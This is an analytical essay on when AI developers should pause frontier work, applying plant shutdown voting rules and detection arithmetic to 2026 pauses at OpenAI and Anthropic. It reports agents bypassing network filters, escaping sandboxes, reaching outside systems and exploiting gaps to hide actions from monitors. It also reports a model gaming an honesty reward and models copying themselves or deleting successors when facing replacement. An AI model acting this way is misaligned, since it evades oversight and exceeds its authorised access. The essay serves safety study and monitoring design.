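The first signal that led staff to stop any work was a security alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials. They began shutting down the test runs that day and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff checked each type of work before it resumed. A review of the agents' written reasoning provided a second kind of evidence that helped explain the behaviour, but it came after the halt.

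OpenAI had a chance to act in late May, about eight weeks before the alert, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observation was. Their staff rebuilt the affected software service, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have prompted a response.

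Monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In plant terms, one channel was on bypass and another had voted to trip but was not connected to the logic solver.

In August, OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's two stated reasons were the July incident and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack skills.

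These two findings do not amount to a 2oo2 vote, because they concern different things. The incident was evidence that models will act outside their instructions, while the finding about Astra showed how much damage a model could do by acting that way. In the cost formula for shutdown systems, the first raises the probability of danger and the second raises the cost of an accident. Either can justify a lower threshold for stopping, but Astra's skill at hacking does not confirm that anything is wrong with its aims.

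OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give an amount. The only figure it published is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### An agent gets past the network filter

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was searching for obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, it began testing the network restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the system blocked the agent's first attempt to contact a public chatbot. The agent then found a way through, asked a simple question about France and sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

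The monitors raised an alert, but the automatic switch that should have ended the run did not work. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. Fortune (2026) had reported at the start of the month that OpenAI's new tools would pause activity automatically if nobody resolved an alert within 30 minutes. The final element failed, as the jammed rods did at Chalk River, so more sensors or a better voting rule would not have helped.

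OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It did so because one agent had disproved part of its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent disproved the first assumption, so a single incident was enough to show the gap in the argument.

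OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents on federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI based its explanation on the network gap, so it is unclear how much the other incidents influenced the decision.

The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, which is close to a proof test. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found software flaws and wrong settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

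The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, found an exploit during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

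### A release shelved after safety tests

OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra model it had launched that month, according to the Wall Street Journal. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the new model did worse in safety tests, and Reuters reported that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, both citing the Journal. The decision affected a product launch and was based on a behavioural test, not an incident.

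A model can distort this type of evidence by recognising that it is being tested. This matters less when the result is bad, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would make the results look too good. A bad result is therefore better evidence of a problem than a good result is of safety.

### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and paused environments

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's first interruption of the year, a small one in February. Staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks. Both signs came from reading the model's output,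 so they were one kind of evidence.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model earns rewards, for about a month. Flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could review them, and the company had found that some runs accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. This was closer to a maintenance shutdown than a trip, because the evidence concerned the training environments.

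The third interruption followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside contractor's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests.

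Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still paused until they had a manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

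The British report added a second observation from a separate organisation, but both observations were of models running without cyber safeguards in hacking tests. Anthropic had also used a different method, auditing its models before release, but it later wrote in its assessment of the incidents that these audits had not detected misalignment this severe. If Anthropic had required both an incident and a worrying audit before pausing, it would not have paused.

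Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. When its new classifier for hacking tests detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, without waiting for human agreement. That is a single-channel trip, but it stops only one task, so a false alarm does little harm.

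### A delay with no signal

Anthropic's longest pause did not follow any signal. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident or credible concern about one caused the delay. The company wanted better security for the model and better alignment before pretraining began.

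UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue during the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

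Evidence of how much a delay sets a developer back is mostly indirect. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic's prospectus had already listed the delay among its risk factors, warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The newsletter also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so outsiders can't check the length of the delay. It accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

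The company's products kept shipping in the meantime, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. That rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because index funds had to buy the shares the same day.

Moving staff also delays other work. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. That effort began in April, before the July incidents, so the August pause did not cause it.

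### How many votes each pause took

| What stopped | First evidence | Other evidence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview training, February (Anthropic) | Odd notes in the model's output | Gaming of an honesty reward, also in its output | Three days of training discarded |
| Changes to training environments, April (Anthropic) | Flawed tasks outpacing review | Accidental training on written reasoning | About a month |
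| Risky use of advanced models in research, July (OpenAI) | Security alert | Link to the Hugging Face intrusion | Varied by type of work |
| Training of models for release, August (OpenAI) | Hugging Face intrusion | Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks |
| Higher-risk training environments, summer (Anthropic) | Three intrusions during tests | A similar incident in British tests | Several weeks, longer for some |
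| Training, testing and tool use of top models, September (OpenAI) | One agent reached the internet | Failure of the automatic stop | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September (OpenAI) | Poor results in safety tests | None known | Release shelved |
| Pretraining of the next model, November (Anthropic) | No incident | None | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause came closest to one-out-of-N voting on a large scale, because one agent's actions in one run stopped nearly all work with the company's most capable models. The July halt was similar. In both cases the signal was something an agent had done, which leaves less room for doubt than a probe score or a grader's opinion, so they don't show that a developer would stop work on this scale because of a single alarming probe.

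None of the pauses is known to have been unfounded. The intrusions were real, and tests during the September pause found weaknesses in the containment, though determined attackers would probably find some in any complex computer system. Finding them justified the repairs, but it does not prove that all the work had to stop.

Justified pauses are also overrepresented in the record. Companies publicise a halt after a confirmed break-in, but they have less reason to announce one caused by a faulty monitor. Alerts that OpenAI's staff clear within 30 minutes don't lead to a pause. Eight interruptions at two companies therefore cannot give a false-alarm rate for pauses.

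## How many independent signals should trip a pause?

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed one kind of evidence, as they would under a one-out-of-N rule, but the companies decided case by case. A developer that fixed a voting rule in advance could estimate how many misaligned models the rule would catch and how often it would stop work unnecessarily. No developer or regulator appears to have published such a rule for misalignment signals. The calculations below apply the plant engineers' method to partly assumed rates, so they illustrate how the rules behave but don't predict how any real set of signals would perform.

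### Votes per review

A pressure transmitter's failure rates are given per hour because it works properly until something breaks. A misalignment signal can work as designed and still miss a misaligned model, so its accuracy each time it is used matters more than its hours in service. The natural unit is therefore a review, in which the developer runs all its signals on a model and decides whether to pause. Each signal has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f per review.

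Suppose N signals each flag a model with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that at least M of them flag it is:

P(at least M flags) = sum, for k from M to N, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k)

C(N, k) again counts the ways to choose k signals from N. Setting p = d gives the chance that the rule catches a misaligned model, and setting p = f gives the chance that it pauses work on a harmless one. For example, if three signals each detect 60% of misaligned models, all three flag a misaligned model 21.6% of the time and exactly two do 43.2% of the time, so a 2oo3 rule catches 64.8%.

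The table compares signals of three qualities. The first has the 38.8% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate that Feng and colleagues measured for a single guard model. The other two are assumed, one middling and one optimistic. Each cell gives the share of misaligned models caught, then the share of harmless models paused.

| Each signal alone | 1oo3 | 2oo3 | 3oo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.8%, 1% | 77%, 3.0% | 33%, 0.03% | 6%, 0.0001% |
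| 60%, 5% | 94%, 14% | 65%, 0.7% | 22%, 0.01% |
| 90%, 5% | 99.9%, 14% | 97%, 0.7% | 73%, 0.01% |

With the best signals, 2oo3 looks as attractive as it does in a plant, because it catches more than a single signal would and raises about a seventh as many false alarms, but with the weakest signals it catches less than a single signal would.

### Why a majority of weak signals catches less than one

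For three independent signals, the 2oo3 detection rate is 3d² − 2d³. Subtracting d, the rate for one signal, gives the gain from voting:

Gain = d × (1 − d) × (2d − 1)

The first two factors are always positive, so the gain has the same sign as the last one, which is positive when d is above one half and negative when it is below. When each signal misses a misaligned model more often than it catches it, the majority usually misses it too. If each signal catches 20% of misaligned models, a 2oo3 rule catches only about 10%.

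By the same formula, voting suppresses false alarms well because false-alarm rates are normally far below one half. Pressure transmitters don't suffer the corresponding loss of detection, because a transmitter that is dead for 38 hours a year is ready for more than 99% of demands.

A developer with weak signals can recover the lost detection by adding signals while still requiring only two votes. If each signal detects 38.8% of misaligned models and has a 1% false-alarm rate, 2oo4 catches 50% of misaligned models, 2oo5 catches 64% and 2oo6 catches 75%. Even with six signals, the combined false-alarm rate is only 0.15%. At this detection rate, a two-vote rule needs at least four signals to catch more misaligned models than a single signal would.

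Another remedy is to loosen each signal's threshold. The 2oo3 rule in the first row has a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, so the thresholds can be loosened until the vote wrongly pauses 1% of harmless models, the same rate as a single strict signal. This happens when each signal flags 5.9% of harmless models. The vote would then catch as many misaligned models as one strict signal if loosening raised each signal's detection rate from 38.8% to 42.5%.

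That is a small rise, and some signals could probably achieve it. Zhang and colleagues' deception probe caught 56.8% of deceptive turns at a false-alarm rate of 2%, three times the share it caught at 1%. Three independent probes like it, each set to a 2% false-alarm rate and voting 2oo3, would catch 60% of deceptive turns with a false-alarm rate of 0.12%. Nobody has built three such probes and shown them to be independent. Ali tested votes among image detectors but left to future work the comparison between a vote and a single detector with a retuned threshold.

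### What shared misses do

Suppose some misaligned models escape all three signals for one reason, such as recognising that they are in a test. At 90% detection, each signal misses 10% of misaligned models. If 30% of those misses are shared, then 3% of misaligned models get past every signal for that reason, and the remaining misses are independent.

The 1oo3 rule then misses 3.0% of misaligned models instead of 0.1%, and the 2oo3 rule misses 4.4% instead of 2.8%. As with transmitters, the shared part narrows the gap between the two rules. The next table gives the share of misaligned models caught at each of the three qualities.

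| Detection rate of each signal | 1oo3, independent | 1oo3, 30% of misses shared | 2oo3, independent | 2oo3, 30% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.8% | 77% | 70% | 33% | 38% |
| 60% | 94% | 85% | 65% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 95.6% |

When signals tend to miss the same misaligned models, the 1oo3 rule always catches fewer of them. The 2oo3 rule catches slightly more if the signals are weak, because signals that miss the same models also tend to catch the same models, so a model that gets one vote is more likely to get a second. This gain is limited, since three signals that always agree catch only what one of them would catch alone.

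The 30% is an assumption, but Feng and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their 38.8% is an average over eight sets of unsafe conversations, each of a different kind. The guard caught 90.8% of the one familiar kind. On the seven unfamiliar kinds its detection rate averaged 31%, ranging from zero for insecure code to 82.7% for replies that try to control the user. Three guards with these rates, missing independently within each kind, would catch 57% of all the conversations under 1oo3 and 39% under 2oo3. If every kind had the same 38.8% detection rate, they would catch 77% and 33%. The difference is Eckhardt and Lee's effect of uneven difficulty, since extra guards don't help with a kind that every guard misses, such as insecure code.

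Even the 57% is optimistic for similar guards, since Feng and colleagues' group of five did slightly worse than one guard. In another experiment, they trained a separate guard on each kind of failure. For each kind, they then tested the guards trained on the other kinds and counted a catch if any of them flagged the conversation. A single guard trained on all the other kinds together did about as well on most kinds and much better on scheming and hidden tool use. It also had one false-alarm rate to control instead of six that could add up.

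Shared misses also make a clean review less reassuring. With three independent signals that each have a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless model is about 860 times as likely as a misaligned one to produce no flags. If 30% of misses and 30% of false alarms are shared, it is only about 29 times as likely. With the weakest signals, it is about 4 times as likely even if the signals are independent, so three clean results from them are weak evidence that a model is harmless.

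### What shared false alarms do

If 30% of false alarms are shared too, the 2oo3 rule loses much of its advantage. When each signal flags 1% of harmless models, the rule would wrongly pause 0.31% of them instead of 0.03%. When each flags 5%, wrongful pauses rise from 0.7% to 1.9%. At that same 5% rate, the 1oo3 rule does slightly better, falling from 14% to 12%, because shared false alarms overlap instead of adding up.

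Of the 0.31%, 0.30% comes from the shared part. Ye notes the same pattern in plants, where two separate false votes within a short time are so rare that the PDS handbook's formula keeps only the shared term. A developer whose voting rule needs two or more signals would therefore learn more by looking for causes of joint false alarms than by refining each signal's own rate. Unfamiliar but harmless material is one such cause, as the Swahili conversations were for Feng and colleagues' anomaly detectors.

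Signals with different names can overlap almost completely. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes five detectors of unfaithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. On 12,004 test cases from eight open models, the severity scores of four detectors had an average correlation of 0.59, and one pair reached 0.94. The fifth was nearly independent of the others. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because several detectors should respond to a bad case. But two detectors never fired alone, so a flag from either would always have been enough to meet a two-vote rule.

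### When signals are unequal

A vote among unequal signals can be worse than its best member. For three signals with detection rates d₁, d₂ and d₃, the 2oo3 rule catches:

d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + d₂d₃ − 2d₁d₂d₃

Ye's formulas for the false trips of dissimilar sensors also add up the products of every pair. Ali's three image classifiers caught 85.0%, 79.1% and 7.5% of 2,000 AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 16.8%, 5.5% and 0.1% of 2,000 real photographs. The table compares their measured votes with the votes we would expect from their separate rates if they voted independently.

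| Rule | Caught, predicted | Caught, measured | False alarms, predicted | False alarms, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo3 | 97.1% | 95.7% | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| 2oo3 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3oo3 | 5.0% | 6.5% | Almost none | None in 2,000 |

The predictions are close except for the 2oo3 rule's false alarms. The 2oo3 rule caught fewer images than either of the two good classifiers would have alone. The third classifier hardly ever votes, so the rule in effect requires both of the others to vote. A developer who adds a weak probe to two good signals and keeps a two-vote rule gets a similar result.

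To avoid this, the developer can weight each signal by how strong its evidence is. A flag has a weight of d/f, which is how many times likelier the flag is if the model is misaligned than if it isn't. A silence has a weight of (1 − d)/(1 − f). If the signals are independent, the developer can multiply the prior odds of misalignment by every signal's weight to get the updated odds.

| Signal | Weight of a flag | Weight of a silence |
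|---|---|---|
| 38.8%, 1% | 39 | 0.62 |
| 60%, 5% | 12 | 0.42 |
| 90%, 5% | 18 | 0.11 |

The signal that misses the most misaligned models also gives the strongest evidence when it does flag a model, because it so rarely flags a harmless one. When it doesn't flag a model, that is only weak evidence that the model is harmless. Simply counting flags leaves out both facts.

Feng and colleagues weight scores instead of votes. They multiply an anomaly detector's score by a fixed weight, add it to the guard's score, and compare the sum with one threshold. Two scores that each fall just short of raising an alarm can then raise one together. They choose the largest weight that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they don't use the unfamiliar failures for tuning. Average detection improved modestly.

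Some evidence is strong enough to trip a pause alone. Suppose a review finds a confirmed incident, such as a model breaking into an outside system, for 10% of misaligned models and 0.01% of harmless ones. Nobody has measured these rates, but they would give the incident a weight of 1,000. By comparison, if three signals each flag 60% of misaligned models and 5% of harmless ones, the combined weight when two flag a model and the third does not is about 61. A sensible rule would then be to pause on a confirmed incident, or on flags from two of the three other signals. This rule catches 68% of misaligned models, compared with 65% for the vote alone, and raises the false alarm rate by only 0.01 percentage points. The gain is small on average, but it includes some models that behave well in every test.

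Assigning such weights requires a judgement about what a finding proves. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, asks researchers to label each main claim as behavioural, functional or causal-mechanistic evidence, and to list two to five other explanations for the behaviour, such as role-play, confusion or following instructions. A developer could also use this list to estimate a signal's false-alarm rate, since each alternative explanation describes a way a harmless model could trigger the signal.

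A single finding can also justify a pause because it discredits the other signals. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, gives the example of reading a model's internals and finding that it is reasoning carefully about how to evade several behavioural tests. Clean results on those tests would then lose their value as evidence. Similarly, if plant operators discovered that two of three transmitters were probably dead, they should not wait for one of those two to confirm the third's reading.

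### Reviewing the same model many times

If a developer reviews a model every week while it trains or is used inside the company, false alarms accumulate. The table gives the chance that a harmless model causes at least one pause in 52 weekly reviews, assuming its false alarms are independent from week to week.

| False-alarm rate of each signal | 1oo3 | 2oo3, independent signals | 2oo3, 30% of false alarms shared |
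|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 31% | 62% |

A 1oo3 rule using signals with a 5% false-alarm rate would pause work on a harmless model about seven times a year. If every such pause stopped all training, staff would probably start to bypass the signals. Ye warns that operators do this with safety functions they no longer trust.

Repeated reviews raise the detection rate only if a later review can catch a model that an earlier one missed. If misses were independent from week to week, a 2oo3 rule that catches 33% of misaligned models per review would catch 80% within four reviews. But a model that hides its aims from a behavioural test will probably hide them from the same test a week later, and then the rate stays near 33%. False alarms may also repeat, because a harmless quirk that trips a probe one week will trip it the next, though staff can investigate the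 quirk once and adjust the probe.

*Putting up Bumpers* raises the further problem that repeated attempts to fix a model can weaken the tests. The essay proposes that a developer who sees a warning sign should look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, fix the problem and try again. Because the developer changes the training in response to the tests, this puts some selection pressure on the model to pass them without having better aims. A clean review after the tenth attempt can therefore be weaker evidence than one after the first. The essay suggests that a developer with a full set of good methods might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm to the tests, but that with only two or three methods, a handful of attempts could be enough to defeat them. These are the researcher's guesses, and the essay recommends adding new tests late in the process as additional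 checks.

### What different cost ratios imply

The expected-cost rule for shutdown systems can also set the number of votes needed for a pause. The table assumes that one reviewed model in 1,000 is dangerously misaligned. It gives the best voting rule for three independent signals, depending on how many times worse it is to miss such a model than to pause work on a harmless one.

| Each signal | Three votes | Two votes | One vote | Pause even with no votes |
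|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.8%, 1% | Up to 1.1 | 1.1 to 67 | 67 to 4,200 | Above 4,200 |
| 60%, 5% | Up to 16 | 16 to 470 | 470 to 13,000 | Above 13,000 |
| 90%, 5% | Up to 29 | 29 to 5,000 | 5,000 to 860,000 | Above 860,000 |

Suppose missing a misaligned model costs $10 billion and stopping one training run unnecessarily costs $10 million, a ratio of 1,000. The developer should then stop the run on one vote with either of the weaker kinds of signal, and on two with the strongest kind. If the pause stops all of the company's frontier work and costs $500 million, the ratio falls to 20 and each kind of signal needs one more vote. These sums are invented, but whatever the sums, a more expensive pause should require more votes. Weak signals should require fewer votes than strong ones because the absence of a vote from a weak signal is little evidence that the model is aligned.

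In the last column, the signals are too weak for the stakes, so even a clean review doesn't justify continuing. If 30% of both misses and false alarms are shared, the limit at which this begins for the strongest signals falls from about 860,000 to 29,000. The boundary between one vote and two rises only from 5,000 to about 6,900.

The assumed share of misaligned models matters as much as the cost ratio, and nobody knows the true share. If one model in 100 is dangerously misaligned, every limit in the table falls by a factor of about ten. But the ranges are fairly wide. The two-vote range for the strongest signals runs from 29 to 5,000, so a developer whose estimate is near the middle, about 380, could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and still choose correctly.

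A developer can require more votes for more disruptive responses. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, the company's monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem. The guide explains that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions and does not prove that the agent disobeyed its instructions. One vote is enough to trip this response, which interrupts only one conversation. A developer could investigate on one vote and pause all work on two, much as Chalk River did with its alarms and trips.

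With a monthly review of three independent signals, each with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless model would trigger about 1.7 investigations a year under such a scheme and a full pause about once in 11 years. A misaligned model would trigger at least an investigation in 94% of reviews. The investigation would have to be quick and use evidence other than the signal that raised the alarm, because rechecking that signal would add little to the first vote.

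### Published triggers

In most published proposals for stopping or escalating, one sufficient reason is enough. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out a sequence of questions, starting with whether the harm is severe enough to justify an international alert by itself. If it isn't, the next questions are whether containing the harm requires several countries to cooperate and whether any irreversible harm reaches beyond the country where it happened. A near miss can also justify an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries. The scheme covers alerts between governments, not pauses, but including near misses would suit a pause rule too.

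The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions that people might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, including apparent deception, pretended alignment, a breakout from containment in a toy example and some degree of independent action. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. This is a one-out-of-N voting rule, and such rules are limited by signals that flag every model. A signal like that has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its flag has a weight of 1 and can't separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. The post's argument therefore depends on treating the whole class of models as dangerous enough to stop.

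Anthropic's essay proposes about half a dozen largely independent methods but does not specify how many signals must agree. Under its standard, a warning sign calls for a response if it leads well-informed experts to think that the model is less aligned than expected, or that it has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. The essay argues that six methods should be enough to detect potentially catastrophic misalignment in early human-level systems. Under a one-vote rule, six independent signals that each catch 38.8% of misaligned models and falsely flag 1% of aligned ones would together catch 95% and falsely flag 6%. If 30% of each signal's misses are shared by all the signals, the six would catch 80%, and adding more signals could not raise that above 82%. The essay's case therefore depends on how independent the methods are, and it recommends building deliberately misaligned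 models to test whether any can evade all of them.

The closest thing to a published count comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a wrongly learned goal
- drift in a model's behaviour over time

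They rate evidence of these from Level 0 to Level 5. Finding two or more indicators in the same system or context is one way to reach Level 3 ("High"), and finding three or more in a single case is one way to reach Level 4 ("Severe").

If the seven indicators were independent signals, each with a 38.8% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the two-indicator rule would catch 83% of misaligned models with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The three-indicator rule would catch 55% with almost no false alarms. But the indicators are kinds of behaviour, not methods of detection, and one observation can count as several. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify one set of experiments as both scheming and self-preservation. In those experiments, models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied themselves to another server or deleted their successor. If every false report counted as two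 indicators, the false-alarm rate of the two-indicator rule could rise from 0.2% to 3.5%.

Such a case also fits two different levels of the scale. Evidence seen only in research settings belongs at Level 1, but two indicators in one system point to Level 3. Counting two methods that separately found the same behaviour would be closer to a vote between channels. Level 2 is something like this, since it covers several research findings that converge on one indicator. The scale doesn't specify a response for any level, so a developer whose model reached Level 3 would still have to decide whether to pause.

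## Where does the comparison with industrial shutdown systems break down?

The calculations for pausing rules use plant engineers' formulas, which assume conditions that AI development often does not meet. Some of the differences make only the numbers unreliable, and the method is still usable. Others make little of the method usable, though a developer still has to answer the questions the engineers ask.

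### Plants have records, but each model is new

A plant takes a transmitter's failure rate from the history of many similar devices. The Norwegian study of shared failures, for instance, covered 1,746 process transmitters. An AI developer has no comparable history, because it builds only a few large models a year and trains each one differently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an engineer who predicts a new product's reliability from older ones assumes that they all belong to one population. The prediction can be wrong because the engineer has seen too few products, or because the new one differs in some way that matters. Nobody can estimate how large an error such a difference causes, because there is no convincing measure of how similar two software products are. For example, Littlewood and Strigini find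 no way to measure how similar building an automatic landing system is to building electronic flight controls.

The first error is large too. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its attempts, and the engineer began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models in a row, the next still has a one in 12 chance of being bad. Even this estimate assumes that the developer knows the first ten were good.

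Mechanical engineers can load a part until it breaks and then run identical parts well below that load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events. An AI model that behaves well on a thousand hard tasks may therefore fail on an ordinary one.

A developer can reply that only the signal needs a known rate, not the model, and that the same audit can examine many models, as AuditBench did with 56. But a program's reliability is always specific to its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a figure from one environment to derive a figure for another. A misalignment signal's environment includes the model it examines, so the signal's accuracy is uncertain again with each new model.

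Industrial failure rates are also less certain than the objection suggests, since sources can differ by a factor of ten for the same equipment. Abrahamsen (2010) argues that a probability figure alone is not enough to verify that a safety function meets its target. Engineers still use uncertain rates to compare designs, and an AI developer can do the same. If one voting rule beats another across the whole plausible range of rates, the developer can rely on that ranking, but not on a precise claim such as "this rule catches 97% of misaligned models."

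### Standards do not predict design faults

Under IEC 61508, misalignment would count as a systematic failure, which people introduce, rather than a random failure caused by wear. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the standard's full definition. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove a systematic failure, and recreating its cause can bring it back.

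Misalignment mostly fits this definition, because every copy of the model has the same trait and restarting the model doesn't remove it. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same situation may not bring out the behaviour every time.

The standard gives such failures no probability and instead prescribes ways of working. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014) lists several, including correct specification, design, testing, review and careful maintenance. The result is a grade called systematic capability. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) describes it as a non-numerical quality expressing how suitable an item is for a function at a given integrity level.

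A voting calculation can leave out the failures that defeat voting. In *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation*, Flammini, Marrone and colleagues (2013) modelled railway control computers that vote two-out-of-three (2oo3). Before allowing for bad maintenance, they calculated one hazardous output in about 690 billion hours, or 79 million years. They treated software errors as unquantifiable and left shared failures out of the model, although they noted that it could include them. The figure therefore excludes mistakes that all three computers share. An AI developer would make the same omission by multiplying the miss rates of three signals that rely on similar AI judges.

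### How little testing can prove

Testing cannot fill this gap when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

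Using several versions does not shorten the test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times as often as independence predicts, but a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of showing a joint failure, so engineers could easily conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can disprove independence in fairly unreliable systems but can never prove it in extremely reliable ones.

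Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a different argument. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Repairs also help less and less. In a command and control system they analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who pauses, retrains a model and resumes cannot assume the earlier clean results still apply.

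These limits matter less for single misalignment signals, whose detection rates are well below 100%. If an audit caught 29 out of 29 misaligned models, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the audit detects more than 90% of models like those. The limits matter more when signals are combined. Three independent signals that each detect 90% of misaligned models would together miss one in 1,000 under 1oo3 voting. Confirming that rate directly with the same confidence would take testing about 3,000 misaligned models without a miss, over 50 times as many as AuditBench had.

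Fast, cheap tests could reach such numbers. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that a function called on once a month meets even their aircraft target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their own paper after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computing makes very extensive testing feasible. They add that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", which decides whether each result is right. In misalignment tests the oracle is often another AI model.

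Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that the British nuclear industry deals with the problem by never assuming, in its guidelines, that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Other safeguards have to provide any further reduction in risk. An AI developer could likewise assume that no combination of signals catches more than nine in ten misaligned models, even if the formula gives a higher figure, and rely on containment for the rest.

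Copying the standard's prescribed methods is a weaker answer. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success, and no agreement on what following them proves about a system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's software part does recommend probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. But the chair of a German standards committee, in a mailing-list message titled *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reports near-universal agreement that the standard's annex on statistical evaluation is not enough, and much disagreement about what should replace it.

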